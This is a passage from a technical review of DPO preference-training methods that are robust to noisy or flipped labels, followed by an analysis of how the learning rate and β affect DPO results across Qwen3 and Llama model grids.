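$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.2, the two coefficients are 1.33 and −0.33. If $m$ is the margin under the true label, the loss is $1.33\,\ell(m) - 0.33\,\ell(-m)$ with probability 0.8, when the recorded label is right, and $1.33\,\ell(-m) - 0.33\,\ell(m)$ with probability 0.2, when the label is swapped. On average, $\ell(m)$ has a coefficient of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 and $\ell(-m)$ has a coefficient of −0.8 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 1.33 = 0, which leaves only the clean DPO loss. In the example above, rDPO would recover the original 90% from the 74% in the noisy labels.

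rDPO gives every pair more weight in the gradient, including pairs whose labels are swapped. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's weight, or 0.33 at ε = 0.2. At that noise rate, correctly labelled pairs outnumber swapped ones four to one, so most of the added weight goes to correct labels.

Because of that bonus, the loss falls without limit as the margin on a pair grows, since $\ell(m)$ approaches zero while $\ell(-m)$ keeps growing. At ε = 0.2 it is about −1.3 at a margin of 4 and −3.3 at a margin of 10. Plain DPO's push fades almost to nothing at large margins, whereas rDPO's never drops below 0.33 at this ε. If the model can tell the swapped pairs from the rest, it can lower the loss indefinitely by fitting each wrong label. The proof that the loss is unbiased assumes a fixed model, so it doesn't cover one that has memorised the particular flips in its training data.

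High flip rates cause further trouble. Chowdhury and colleagues also calculate the variance that flips add to the loss. For a pair with margin $m$, their formula implies a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}{1-2\varepsilon}\,|m|$$

This is 0.67 times the margin at ε = 0.2 and 2.4 times the margin at ε = 0.4. The weights also become more alike. At ε = 0.4 they range from 2 to 3, so rDPO begins to resemble the unweighted baseline that produced summaries repeating one word in the original DPO experiments.

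Chowdhury and colleagues start from a less drastic correction, the likelihood of the noisy labels, which gives the loss $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$. They reject it because its average differs from the clean loss, and their experiments don't include it. The averages do differ, but with enough labels and the right ε, the loss still has its minimum at the true preference. It also can't fall below $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, and at ε = 0.2, its gradient with respect to the margin m has a magnitude of only 0.05 on a swapped pair with m = −4.

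### Dr. DPO and ROPO

Neither cDPO nor rDPO tries to work out which labels are wrong. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, do so indirectly, by giving less weight to pairs with a high loss. Their method, Dr. DPO, replaces the average loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\log\sigma(m)}{\beta'}\right)\right]$$

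The new setting β′ controls how strongly the loss discounts such pairs. For two pairs with DPO losses of 0.1 and 1.0, plain DPO multiplies both gradients by 1. At the default β′ = 1, Dr. DPO multiplies the first by 1.42 and the second by 0.58. At β′ = 0.1, which Wu and colleagues use in their illustration, the multipliers are 2.0 and 0.0002, so the second pair has almost no effect on the update. A very large β′ gives plain DPO again.

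The "Dr." in Dr. DPO stands for "distributionally robustifying", which is misleading. Distributionally robust optimisation normally prepares a model for the worst plausible reweighting of its data, so it gives more weight to the pairs with the highest loss. Dr. DPO instead uses the best case, the reweighting under which the labels look most likely, so it gives those pairs less weight. This makes sense if a high loss usually means a wrong label, but is harmful if it usually means a hard but correct one.

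At β′ = 1 the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising the average of σ(m). The combined gradient weight is then proportional to σ(m)σ(−m), which is the same at a margin of 4 as at −4. A pair on which the model is already confident therefore adds little to the gradient, whether or not the model agrees with the label.

ROPO, the 2024 method of Liang and colleagues, arrives at almost the same loss by another route. Its main ingredient is σ(−m), which is just 1 − σ(m). Since σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, random flips change the expected value from σ(−m) to

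$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon$$

Randomly flipping labels at any rate ε below 50% only rescales and shifts the expected value of the loss σ(−m), so the best model stays the same and training doesn't require knowing ε. The drawback is that the loss doesn't account for how strong a preference is. If 60% of people prefer A, the ideal margin under this loss is infinite, whereas under DPO it is 0.4. To limit this, ROPO keeps a small share of the DPO loss, and its recommended setting gives coefficients of 0.25 for DPO and 3.48 for σ(−m).

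ROPO then alternates between training and filtering. After each round, it drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each dropped prompt, it samples new answers from the model, pairs them with the original answers as the rejected side, and adds the pair with the lowest loss. The loss therefore has to separate wrong labels from right ones before training has finished. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries, pairs with swapped labels made up 60% of the fifth with the highest ROPO loss and about 34% of the fifth with the highest DPO loss.

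The table compares the gradient weights of a correctly labelled pair (margin 4) and a swapped pair (margin −4), assuming 20% random flips and ε = 0.2. The last column gives the margin at which right and wrong labels balance if the model treats all pairs alike.

| Loss | Weight, correct label | Weight, swapped label | Margin at balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.018 | 0.982 | 1.4 |
| cDPO | −0.182 | 0.782 | 0.75 |
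| rDPO | 0.351 | 1.315 | None |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.022 | 0.022 | None |
| ROPO | 0.066 | 0.306 | 3.8 |

"None" means that the margin keeps growing, as it would under DPO with perfectly clean, unanimous labels.

### Tests with random flips

In the first test, which suited rDPO well, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs to write positive film reviews and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. DPO averaged 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 when 40% of the labels were flipped at random. With the same noise, rDPO scored 0.99, SLiC 0.90, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. Label smoothing, which cDPO uses, therefore made DPO worse, but it helped a reward model trained on the same kind of labels. It raised the score after PPO from 0.78 to 0.87, and the unbiased correction raised it to 0.94.

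Wu and colleagues ran a larger comparison with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. They measured preference accuracy on test pairs and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Method | Accuracy, 0% flipped | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, 0% | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
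| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy throughout, but it is only slightly less sensitive to flipped labels than DPO. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, Dr. DPO lost 7.4 points of accuracy and DPO lost 8.4. Most of Dr. DPO's lead at 40% was already there with no labels flipped. Wu and colleagues take that early lead as a sign of errors in the original labels, which is plausible for this dataset, though a change in the loss could also help for reasons unrelated to noise. Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped. Wrong labels should not improve a model, so the win rates probably contain several points of chance variation.

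Liang and colleagues tested two models on three datasets. In all six combinations, rDPO did slightly worse than DPO when no label flips were added and better when 40% of labels were flipped. The gain at 40% ranged from half a point to 10.8 points and was largest for Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries, where DPO had fallen from 56.8% to 35.2%. At 40%, cDPO did better than DPO on all three datasets with Llama-2-7B but worse on all three with Mistral 7B, once by 24 points.

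ROPO beat every other method in these tests. With 40% of labels flipped, its win rate on Reddit summaries was 79.2% with Llama-2-7B and 75.8% with Mistral 7B. However, it led DPO on summaries by at least 16 points even without added flips. Liang and colleagues again attribute this lead to errors already in the labels, but ROPO also trains on new answers from the model, which may help regardless of label quality.

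They separated the ingredients for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback:

| Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, filtering and new answers | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

The paper calls filtering the most effective part, but in these figures the loss contributed more when 40% of the labels were flipped. It added 3.7 points, and filtering added another 1.7. On the original labels, the loss alone lowered performance by 1.4 points, and ROPO outperformed DPO only with the new answers.

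A retest by another group helps to check these results. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, trained Llama-2-7B with several losses and used GPT-5.1 to compare 800 answers from each model with answers from plain DPO. The table gives each method's wins minus its defeats as a percentage of all comparisons, so a negative number means the method did worse than DPO. The table also includes the group's own method, PACMR-DPO, which learns how much weight to give each pair.

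| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | Summaries, 40% | Dialogue, 20% | Dialogue, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | −22 | −15 | −21 | −9 |
| rDPO | +33 | +41 | +25 | +22 |
| Dr. DPO | +44 | +37 | +40 | +24 |
| PACMR-DPO | +48 | +50 | +45 | +24 |

These are large gains for rDPO and Dr. DPO, found by researchers who had no stake in either. They are also much larger than the differences in preference accuracy that Wu and colleagues found, which fits the earlier point that accuracy on stored pairs is not the same as the quality of new answers. cDPO did worse than DPO at every flip rate.

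Differences in gradient size complicate nearly all such comparisons. At a margin of zero and ε = 0.4, the gradient weight is 0.1 under cDPO, 0.5 under DPO and 2.5 under rDPO. With the same learning rate, cDPO may train too little and rDPO may get further in the same number of steps. Adaptive optimisers offset much of this difference, but probably not all. A fair test would tune the learning rate and β separately for each loss.

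### Errors that depend on length

Random flips are the easiest case for these methods, because the model can still learn the right pattern from the correct labels. *Learning Where It Matters* uses a harder test, with length-dependent flips that favour shorter answers. It compares DPO and Dr. DPO with its own method, geometric anchor preference optimisation (GAPO). GAPO nudges the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average margin in a batch, measures how far each pair's margin drops, and gives less weight to the pairs whose margins drop most.

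| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

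With 10% of labels flipped by length, Dr. DPO still led DPO by 10 points. With 20% or more flipped, it did worse than both DPO and guessing, probably because Dr. DPO preserves whatever pattern the model has learned. Suppose the better answer was the longer one in half of the original pairs. Flipping 40% of all pairs by length would leave the shorter answer winning about 90% of the time, so "shorter is better" would fit the labels better than quality does. The correct labels that contradict this rule would then have the highest losses, and Dr. DPO would give them less weight, as if they were mistakes.

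GAPO's accuracy fell more slowly, but at 40% noise it was level with DPO's at 52.0%, barely above chance. Its weights also don't identify wrong labels reliably. With 20% random flips, swapped pairs made up 30% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, so most of these pairs were labelled correctly.

*Learning Where It Matters* followed the same protocol as Wu and colleagues and probably reused their published accuracies for Dr. DPO, so its random-flip columns are not an independent check on that method. The Dr. DPO accuracies in the two papers match to one decimal place at all five flip rates, which would be very unlikely in a new set of runs. The DPO accuracies match at 10% and 30%, but those in *Learning Where It Matters* are 0.3 points lower at 0%, 1.6 higher at 20% and 1.8 higher at 40%. A partial rerun or a copying error could explain why only some of the DPO figures differ. At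 40%, Dr. DPO leads DPO by 3.6 points using Wu and colleagues' DPO figure, but by only 1.8 using the one in *Learning Where It Matters*.

A smaller test in the same paper used Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback with 20% of the labels flipped at random. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval were 27.4% for Dr. DPO, 27.8% for GAPO and 25.1% for SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model. The 0.4-point gap between Dr. DPO and GAPO is smaller than the standard deviation between GAPO's seeds, which was 0.7 points without the flips.

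### DPO-PRO and the price of caution

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, prepare for the worst case in the usual sense. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a soft label $q$, an estimate of the probability that people prefer answer A. Such estimates can come from several annotators' votes or from a reward model's scores. DPO-PRO then assumes that the true probability is as far from $q$ as a setting ρ allows, in whichever direction hurts the current model most. If the model favours A, training uses

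$$\hat{p} = \max\left(0,\; q - \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}\right)$$

If the model favours B, DPO-PRO adds the square root instead, capping the resulting label at 1. At ρ = 0.1, a soft label of 90% becomes 81% for a model that already favours A. A soft label of 60% becomes 45%, so training pushes a model that favours A towards B. But once the model favours B, the 60% becomes 75% and training pushes it back towards A. The best margin for such a pair is therefore exactly zero. At ρ = 0.1, this happens for every soft label between about 35% and 65%, so DPO-PRO in effect ignores those pairs.

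To test it, Kim and colleagues used UltraFeedback prompts and treated a reward model's preferences as the truth. They mixed each soft label with its opposite in proportion α and trained Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). The table shows how often the same reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
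| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The strictest setting performed worst of all the methods on clean labels and best at α = 0.6. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it also scored lower than DPO on clean labels (40.3% against 43.8%) and slightly higher at α = 0.6 (28.0% against 27.0%).

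The success at α = 0.6 is less impressive than it looks, because mixing in more than half of the opposite preference reverses the original one. For example, a true preference of 90% becomes a soft label of 42%. Every soft label in that condition lies between 40% and 60%, which is inside the range that DPO-PRO ignores at ρ = 0.1. Its ideal model would therefore stay at the reference model, which is a good response to reversed labels. Comparing the methods with the untouched SFT model would show whether any of them gained from training on such labels.

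At α = 0.3, a more realistic level, DPO and Dr. DPO both beat every version of DPO-PRO, according to both the reward model's scores and the judge. The paper says DPO-PRO did best on the reward-based measures at all noise levels, but its results contradict this.

Results were better on a second task, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote rules for deciding which mothers a phone-based health programme should call. At α = 0.3, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO 45.0%. On clean labels the order was reversed, with DPO at 55.0%, Dr. DPO at 40.0% and DPO-PRO at 35.3%. Adding noise thus seems to have nearly doubled DPO-PRO's win rate. Its theory does not predict this, so chance may have played a large part.

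DPO-PRO helps only if someone has collected several votes per pair, kept a judge's probabilities or smoothed the labels first. When each pair has a single yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the square root is zero and the loss is plain DPO.

### Learning the weights

Qu and colleagues train a small network to produce the weights instead of choosing a formula for them. For each pair, the network receives the sum of the two answers' implied rewards and the difference between them. Earlier methods of this kind usually tuned the network on a small set of trusted labels, but their method, PACMR-DPO, uses a consistency test. It translates each prompt from English into Chinese and back, and favours weights that lead the model to the same preference for both versions.

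The learned weights pick out many wrong labels at moderate noise, but they do so less well at higher noise. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, correctly labelled pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40% flipped, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On dialogue with 40% flipped, they were almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

With 800 comparisons per method, differences of 3 or 4 points in the earlier table could be due to chance. PACMR-DPO was clearly ahead of Dr. DPO on summaries at 40% flips, and on dialogue at 30%, where it led by 17 points. Qu and colleagues also tested a fixed weight of σ(m), which by the argument above should behave much like Dr. DPO at its default setting. On summaries, the fixed weight won 55.0%, 61.5% and 49.4% of comparisons at the three flip rates, and Dr. DPO won 55.4%, 60.9% and 49.6%, so much of the benefit does not require a learned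 network.

The consistency test uses a pair only if the model's confidence in the preference reaches a set threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 cut the win rate on summaries with 20% of labels flipped from 61.6% to 50.9%, below Dr. DPO's. The test also doesn't protect against systematic errors, because a model that has learned to prefer short answers, for example, will prefer them for both versions of a prompt.

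### How would anyone know the flip rate?

The researchers in these experiments know the flip rate because they add the flips themselves, but in practice it has to be guessed, and rDPO is affected differently by low and high guesses. Suppose again that 90% of people prefer A. If 20% of labels flip and one assumes 10%, rDPO corrects too little but still learns a preference of 80%, which is better than DPO's 74%. If 10% flip and one assumes 20%, the formula gives a target probability of 103%. No model can reach that, so the margin grows without limit however many people vote on the pair, and the correction can push the model further off than the noise would have.

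Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. On Anthropic's dialogue data they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 worked best. With that value, rDPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over the SFT model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. But they chose ε using part of the test set and gave cDPO the value that suited rDPO, which somewhat favours rDPO in the comparison. An ε of 0.1 is also a poor estimate of the dataset's real error rate, since the work described earlier found that 25% of its labels contradicted a trained model. The best ε is therefore partly a tuning choice, like β.

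Cross-validation is possible even if the validation labels are noisy, as long as their errors are random. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, its measured accuracy is

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

Better models still score higher, but a 20% flip rate shrinks a real difference of 2 points to 1.2, about the standard error with 2,000 pairs. If the errors depended on length, the same procedure would favour the model that had best learned that bias.

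Liang and colleagues point out that rDPO is noise-tolerant only if ε equals the true flip rate, and cDPO only if ε = 0.5, where its ideal margin is zero and it learns nothing. Methods without ε also rely on a guess about the noise. ROPO's filter removes a fixed 20% of pairs. Liang and colleagues recommend that figure because preference data usually contain 20–30% noise, but they list the fixed share as a limitation. Dr. DPO's best β′ falls as noise rises, although Wu and colleagues found that the default of 1 generally worked.

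Relabelling a random sample measures the error rate more directly. If careful annotators check 300 pairs and find 60 wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 20%, give or take about 4.5 points. They can also record whether the wrong labels tend to favour longer answers, come from one annotator, or occur on one kind of prompt. ε doesn't capture these patterns, and the length experiment suggests that they matter more than the error rate.

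## How much depends on the learning rate and β?

Every DPO run needs a learning rate and a value of β, and a bad choice can outweigh the gain from DPO. Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO added 176 points to a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a chat rating scale, but the best and worst settings were 295 points apart. Other studies, using different tasks and measures, found that the learning rate and β hardly matter.

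### How the two settings interact

β determines how large a log-ratio gap a pair needs before the weight on its gradient fades, and the learning rate determines how fast the gap grows. Since a real run stops after a fixed number of steps, its end point depends on both.

Under plain gradient descent, a lower β lets each pair keep influencing the model for longer but also makes every step smaller. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* tested the combined effect by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset at a single learning rate. The final KL divergence from the reference model was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at the smallest β tested the model hardly moved. The usual rule that a lower β takes the model further from its reference holds for the ideal solution, which a short run may never approach.

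The paper explains the hump by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once its gradient falls below some threshold τ:

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h) = \tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If β is below 2τ, the gradient starts out under the threshold and the model stays at its reference. The gap is largest at about β = 4.6τ and shrinks as β increases further. In this experiment τ was about 0.0006, so the model starts to move away from its reference only above about β = 0.0012. Because τ was fitted to the same runs, the formula accounts for the shape of the curve but can't be used to predict where the peak will be.

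### What Adam changes

Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers divide each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying every gradient by ten leaves the steps unchanged. The β that multiplies the DPO gradient therefore largely cancels, and β mainly affects when the weight on each preference pair fades.

A simplified calculation shows the difference. It assumes that there is one pair, that its gap grows in proportion to its gradient, and that Adam only cancels the factor β. The learning rate is set so that, at β = 0.1, the gap would grow by 50 in a short run if the weight stayed at its initial 0.5. The table gives the gap at the end of training.

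| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, short run | 5 | 22 | 7 |
| Adam, short run | 44 | 22 | 5 |
| Plain gradient descent, 100 times as many steps | 218 | 69 | 12 |
| Adam, 100 times as many steps | 457 | 69 | 9 |

With plain gradient descent, the short run has the same hump as the HelpSteer3 experiment. With Adam, lowering β always widens the gap, but how much depends on the length of the run. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the gap in the short run and multiplies it by almost seven in the long one. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold has the same effect here as taking a hundred times as many steps.

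Runs with matching loss curves can produce very different models. With Adam, dividing β by ten and multiplying the learning rate by ten gives exactly the same loss at every step, but the short run ends with a gap of 218 instead of 22. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* reports real runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold.

Adam doesn't fully cancel differences in gradient size, because it adds a small constant to the number it divides by. Gradients that are tiny compared with this constant still produce smaller steps. The same paper found that AdamW runs on UltraFeedback also got worse when β was very small.

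Raising the learning rate and raising β had opposite effects in *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026), where a language model edits molecules to improve their properties. Higher learning rates led to larger edits and more successes, while higher values of β led to fewer successes and kept the molecules slightly closer to the originals.

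### Steps, batch size and rounding

An Adam step moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient, so the learning rate times the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a parameter can move. The number of steps is the number of pairs times the number of passes (epochs), divided by the batch size. One pass over 60,000 pairs takes 469 steps with batches of 128 and 1,875 steps with batches of 32. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, so some of the extra steps cancel out, but anyone reusing a learning rate still needs to know the batch size and number of passes it was used with. Extra passes also give the model more chance to memorise wrong labels.

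The best learning rate also depends on the number format. Many training programs store parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.0000005 is lost to rounding unless the program also keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameters. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) measured this effect when training only the last $k$ blocks (layers) of a model. The best learning rate fell roughly as $1/k$ with a 32-bit copy and as $1/\sqrt{k}$ without one. For a 32-block model, going from training the last block to training all of them therefore means dividing the learning rate by about 32 with the copy and by about 6 without it.

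This regularity lets people tune with less compute by searching for the best learning rate on the last block and then rescaling it. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues could try five learning rates in about half the GPU time of one full run. But they define the best learning rate as the one with the lowest training loss, and a low DPO loss is weak evidence of a good model.

### The Qwen3 grids

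Mahadik and colleagues trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with DPO on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset of about 259,000 pairs from the Olmo 3 project. They trained for one pass through the DPO data, which took 2,031 steps, using AdamW and a batch size of 128. For each model, they tried all nine combinations of three learning rates (1×10⁻⁶, 2×10⁻⁶ and 4×10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They also tried more combinations in promising areas, for a total of 70 runs. They repeated the nine combinations on three Llama models, and on all five Qwen3 models with UltraFeedback as the training data. The results come from the seven fixed tests and four judged chat evaluations described earlier.

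The 295-point gap at 4 billion parameters is on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings, and means that the model with the best settings would beat the one with the worst about 84.5% of the time. The best DPO model scored 176 points above the SFT model, which corresponds to winning 73.3% of the time. The worst DPO model was therefore about 120 points below the SFT model and would beat it only about a third of the time. None of these settings was extreme, since the learning rate ranged from 1×10⁻⁶ to 8×10⁻⁶ and β from 0.01 to 0.08, and published DPO recipes differ by more than that.

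The best settings depended on model size and on what the researchers measured. Each table entry gives the learning rate in millionths, then β. An asterisk marks a learning rate at the edge of the range tested for that model.

| Parameters | Best on chat | Best on fixed tests | Best on all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8*, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 4, 0.01 |
| 1.7 billion | 4, 0.02 | 8*, 0.01 | 8*, 0.01 |
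| 4 billion | 0.4*, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 0.4*, 0.01 | 4*, 0.01 | 1, 0.01 |
| 14 billion | 0.4, 0.01 | 4*, 0.02 | 0.4, 0.01 |

The best learning rates for fixed tests and for chat differed fivefold at 4 billion parameters, as mentioned earlier, and tenfold at 8 and 14 billion. A developer who tunes on mathematics and multiple-choice questions could easily end up with a model that is worse at chat.

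The larger Qwen3 models generally worked best with lower learning rates. This seems at odds with the over-optimisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, in which the smallest Pythia model moved furthest from its reference and got worse soonest. The model families, data and range of β all differed, so the results may not conflict, but the discrepancy is a reason not to assume that the Qwen3 trend holds generally.

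Since β = 0.01 was the lowest value tested, the true best may be lower. The grids also stopped short of the common default of 0.1, so they can't show how it would have compared. The exact winner in each cell is uncertain too. When Mahadik and colleagues repeatedly resampled the eleven evaluations, the same combination out of the nine came first only 48–71% of the time, depending on model size. On the chat evaluations alone, the figure was 52–94%. The single training seed per combination adds to the uncertainty.

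### Validation loss as a guide to settings

Choosing settings by validation loss worked badly for chat in the main grids and little better for the fixed tests, where the average regret was 0.50. Preference accuracy on the training pairs was no more reliable. With β held fixed, its rank correlation with overall quality was 0.95 and 1.00 for the two smallest models but −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 for the other three.

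In a preliminary experiment by the same group, validation loss was a better guide to performance on the fixed tests. For each model size, a search algorithm tried to minimise the loss in 20 runs over a wider range of settings. Lower loss went with better scores on the fixed tests (average rank correlation 0.67) but hardly at all with better chat (0.16). The run with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.16 on the fixed tests and 0.39 on chat. At 1.7 billion parameters, it came 16th out of 18 on chat.

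These runs started from differently trained SFT models, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from the main grids. They still suggest that validation loss may help rule out bad settings in a wide search when the goal is accuracy on fixed tests. For chat, choosing by validation loss seems to lead to learning rates that are too high. At 4 billion parameters, the search selected a learning rate of 26 millionths, 65 times the rate that did best on chat in the main grid.

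### Do good settings carry over?

A learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 was the best of the nine shared combinations for both of the smallest models. At 4 billion parameters it was almost the worst, with a regret of 0.997, but at 8 billion its regret was only 0.287. Model size alone can't easily explain this pattern, and with one seed per run, some of the variation may be chance.

The ranking of the nine combinations also differed between small and large models, a broader pattern that is harder to attribute to chance. On the chat evaluations, the rankings were similar between the two smallest models (a correlation of 0.70) and among the three largest (0.48 to 0.82), but every correlation between a small and a large model was negative (−0.13 to −0.72). Tuning on a small model to save money could therefore lead to worse settings for a large model than choosing at random.

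Similar size did not make settings transferable between model families either. The rankings for Qwen3 and Llama models agreed for the smallest pair (0.67) but were reversed for the middle pair (−0.67) and the 8-billion-parameter pair (−0.40).

The most striking failure came from changing the dataset. The next table compares each model's best of the nine combinations on Dolci-Instruct-DPO with its best on UltraFeedback, judged on all eleven evaluations.

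| Parameters | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci settings on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback settings on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 billion | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8 billion | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

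For the two largest models, the best settings for one dataset were the worst of the nine for the other. The resulting regret of 1.00 is based only on rank, so it doesn't show how much worse the quality was.

Mahadik and colleagues conclude that settings don't transfer across training datasets, but the two datasets differ in size as well as content. UltraFeedback supplied 60,000 pairs, so its runs had 469 steps, compared with 2,031 on Dolci. For the two largest models, the learning rate times the number of steps comes to about 0.0020 on Dolci and 0.0019 on UltraFeedback. Perhaps these models needed about the same total movement in their weights, so the shorter runs needed a higher learning rate. This would not explain the change in β, or why the smaller models did best with the same learning rate on both datasets. A fair test would train on 60,000 pairs from each. Either way, a recipe copied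 from one dataset may not suit another, but if run length is the cause, adjusting the learning rate for the number of steps might make much of the recipe usable.

### Checking runs early

If settings have to be tuned afresh each time, short trials can save compute. Mahadik and colleagues evaluated checkpoints throughout training and found that after 600 steps, about 30% of a run, the ranking of the combinations of settings resembled the final one. The correlations were between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three smallest models, 0.76 at 8 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion. At 4 billion, the combination that led at that point also finished first. For two of the three Llama models, 20% of the run was enough to identify the best combination.

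Training nine candidates for 30% of a run and finishing only the leader takes as much computing time as 3.4 full runs, instead of nine. That doesn't include evaluation, which took up 29% of the computing time in this project. Checking too early is risky. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, the correlation with the final chat ranking was 0.08 after 96 steps and 0.72 after 144.

These trials were the early parts of full-length runs, in which the learning rate declined gradually over all 2,031 steps. The study doesn't show that separate short runs, with the learning rate falling to zero by step 600, would rank the candidates equally well.

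The group also compared search algorithms that use earlier results to choose each new hyperparameter combination. In simulations based on the completed runs, several of them beat random search when given time for about eight consecutive runs on each of two machines. None did when there was time for only about two runs in total.

### Why some studies find little sensitivity

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They used the correct label as the preferred answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. Accuracy was 89.72%, 89.75% and 89.69% at β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The lowest learning rate gave 89.75% and the highest 89.61%. With about 40,000 test questions, the standard error is 0.15 points, so these results are practically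 the same.

DPO had little to offer here, since it raised the best SFT accuracy by only 0.18 points. It also had little room to do damage, because the task has just two possible answers. If $p$ is the probability of the correct one, the other has probability $1-p$. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang give has no reference model, so at β = 1 it becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = -\log p$$

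which is exactly the SFT loss. Other values of β change how quickly the weights fade but not which answer should win. Probability can't leak to a third answer, and accuracy doesn't register how wide the gap has become. The experiment thus removes most of the ways in which a bad setting harms a chatbot.

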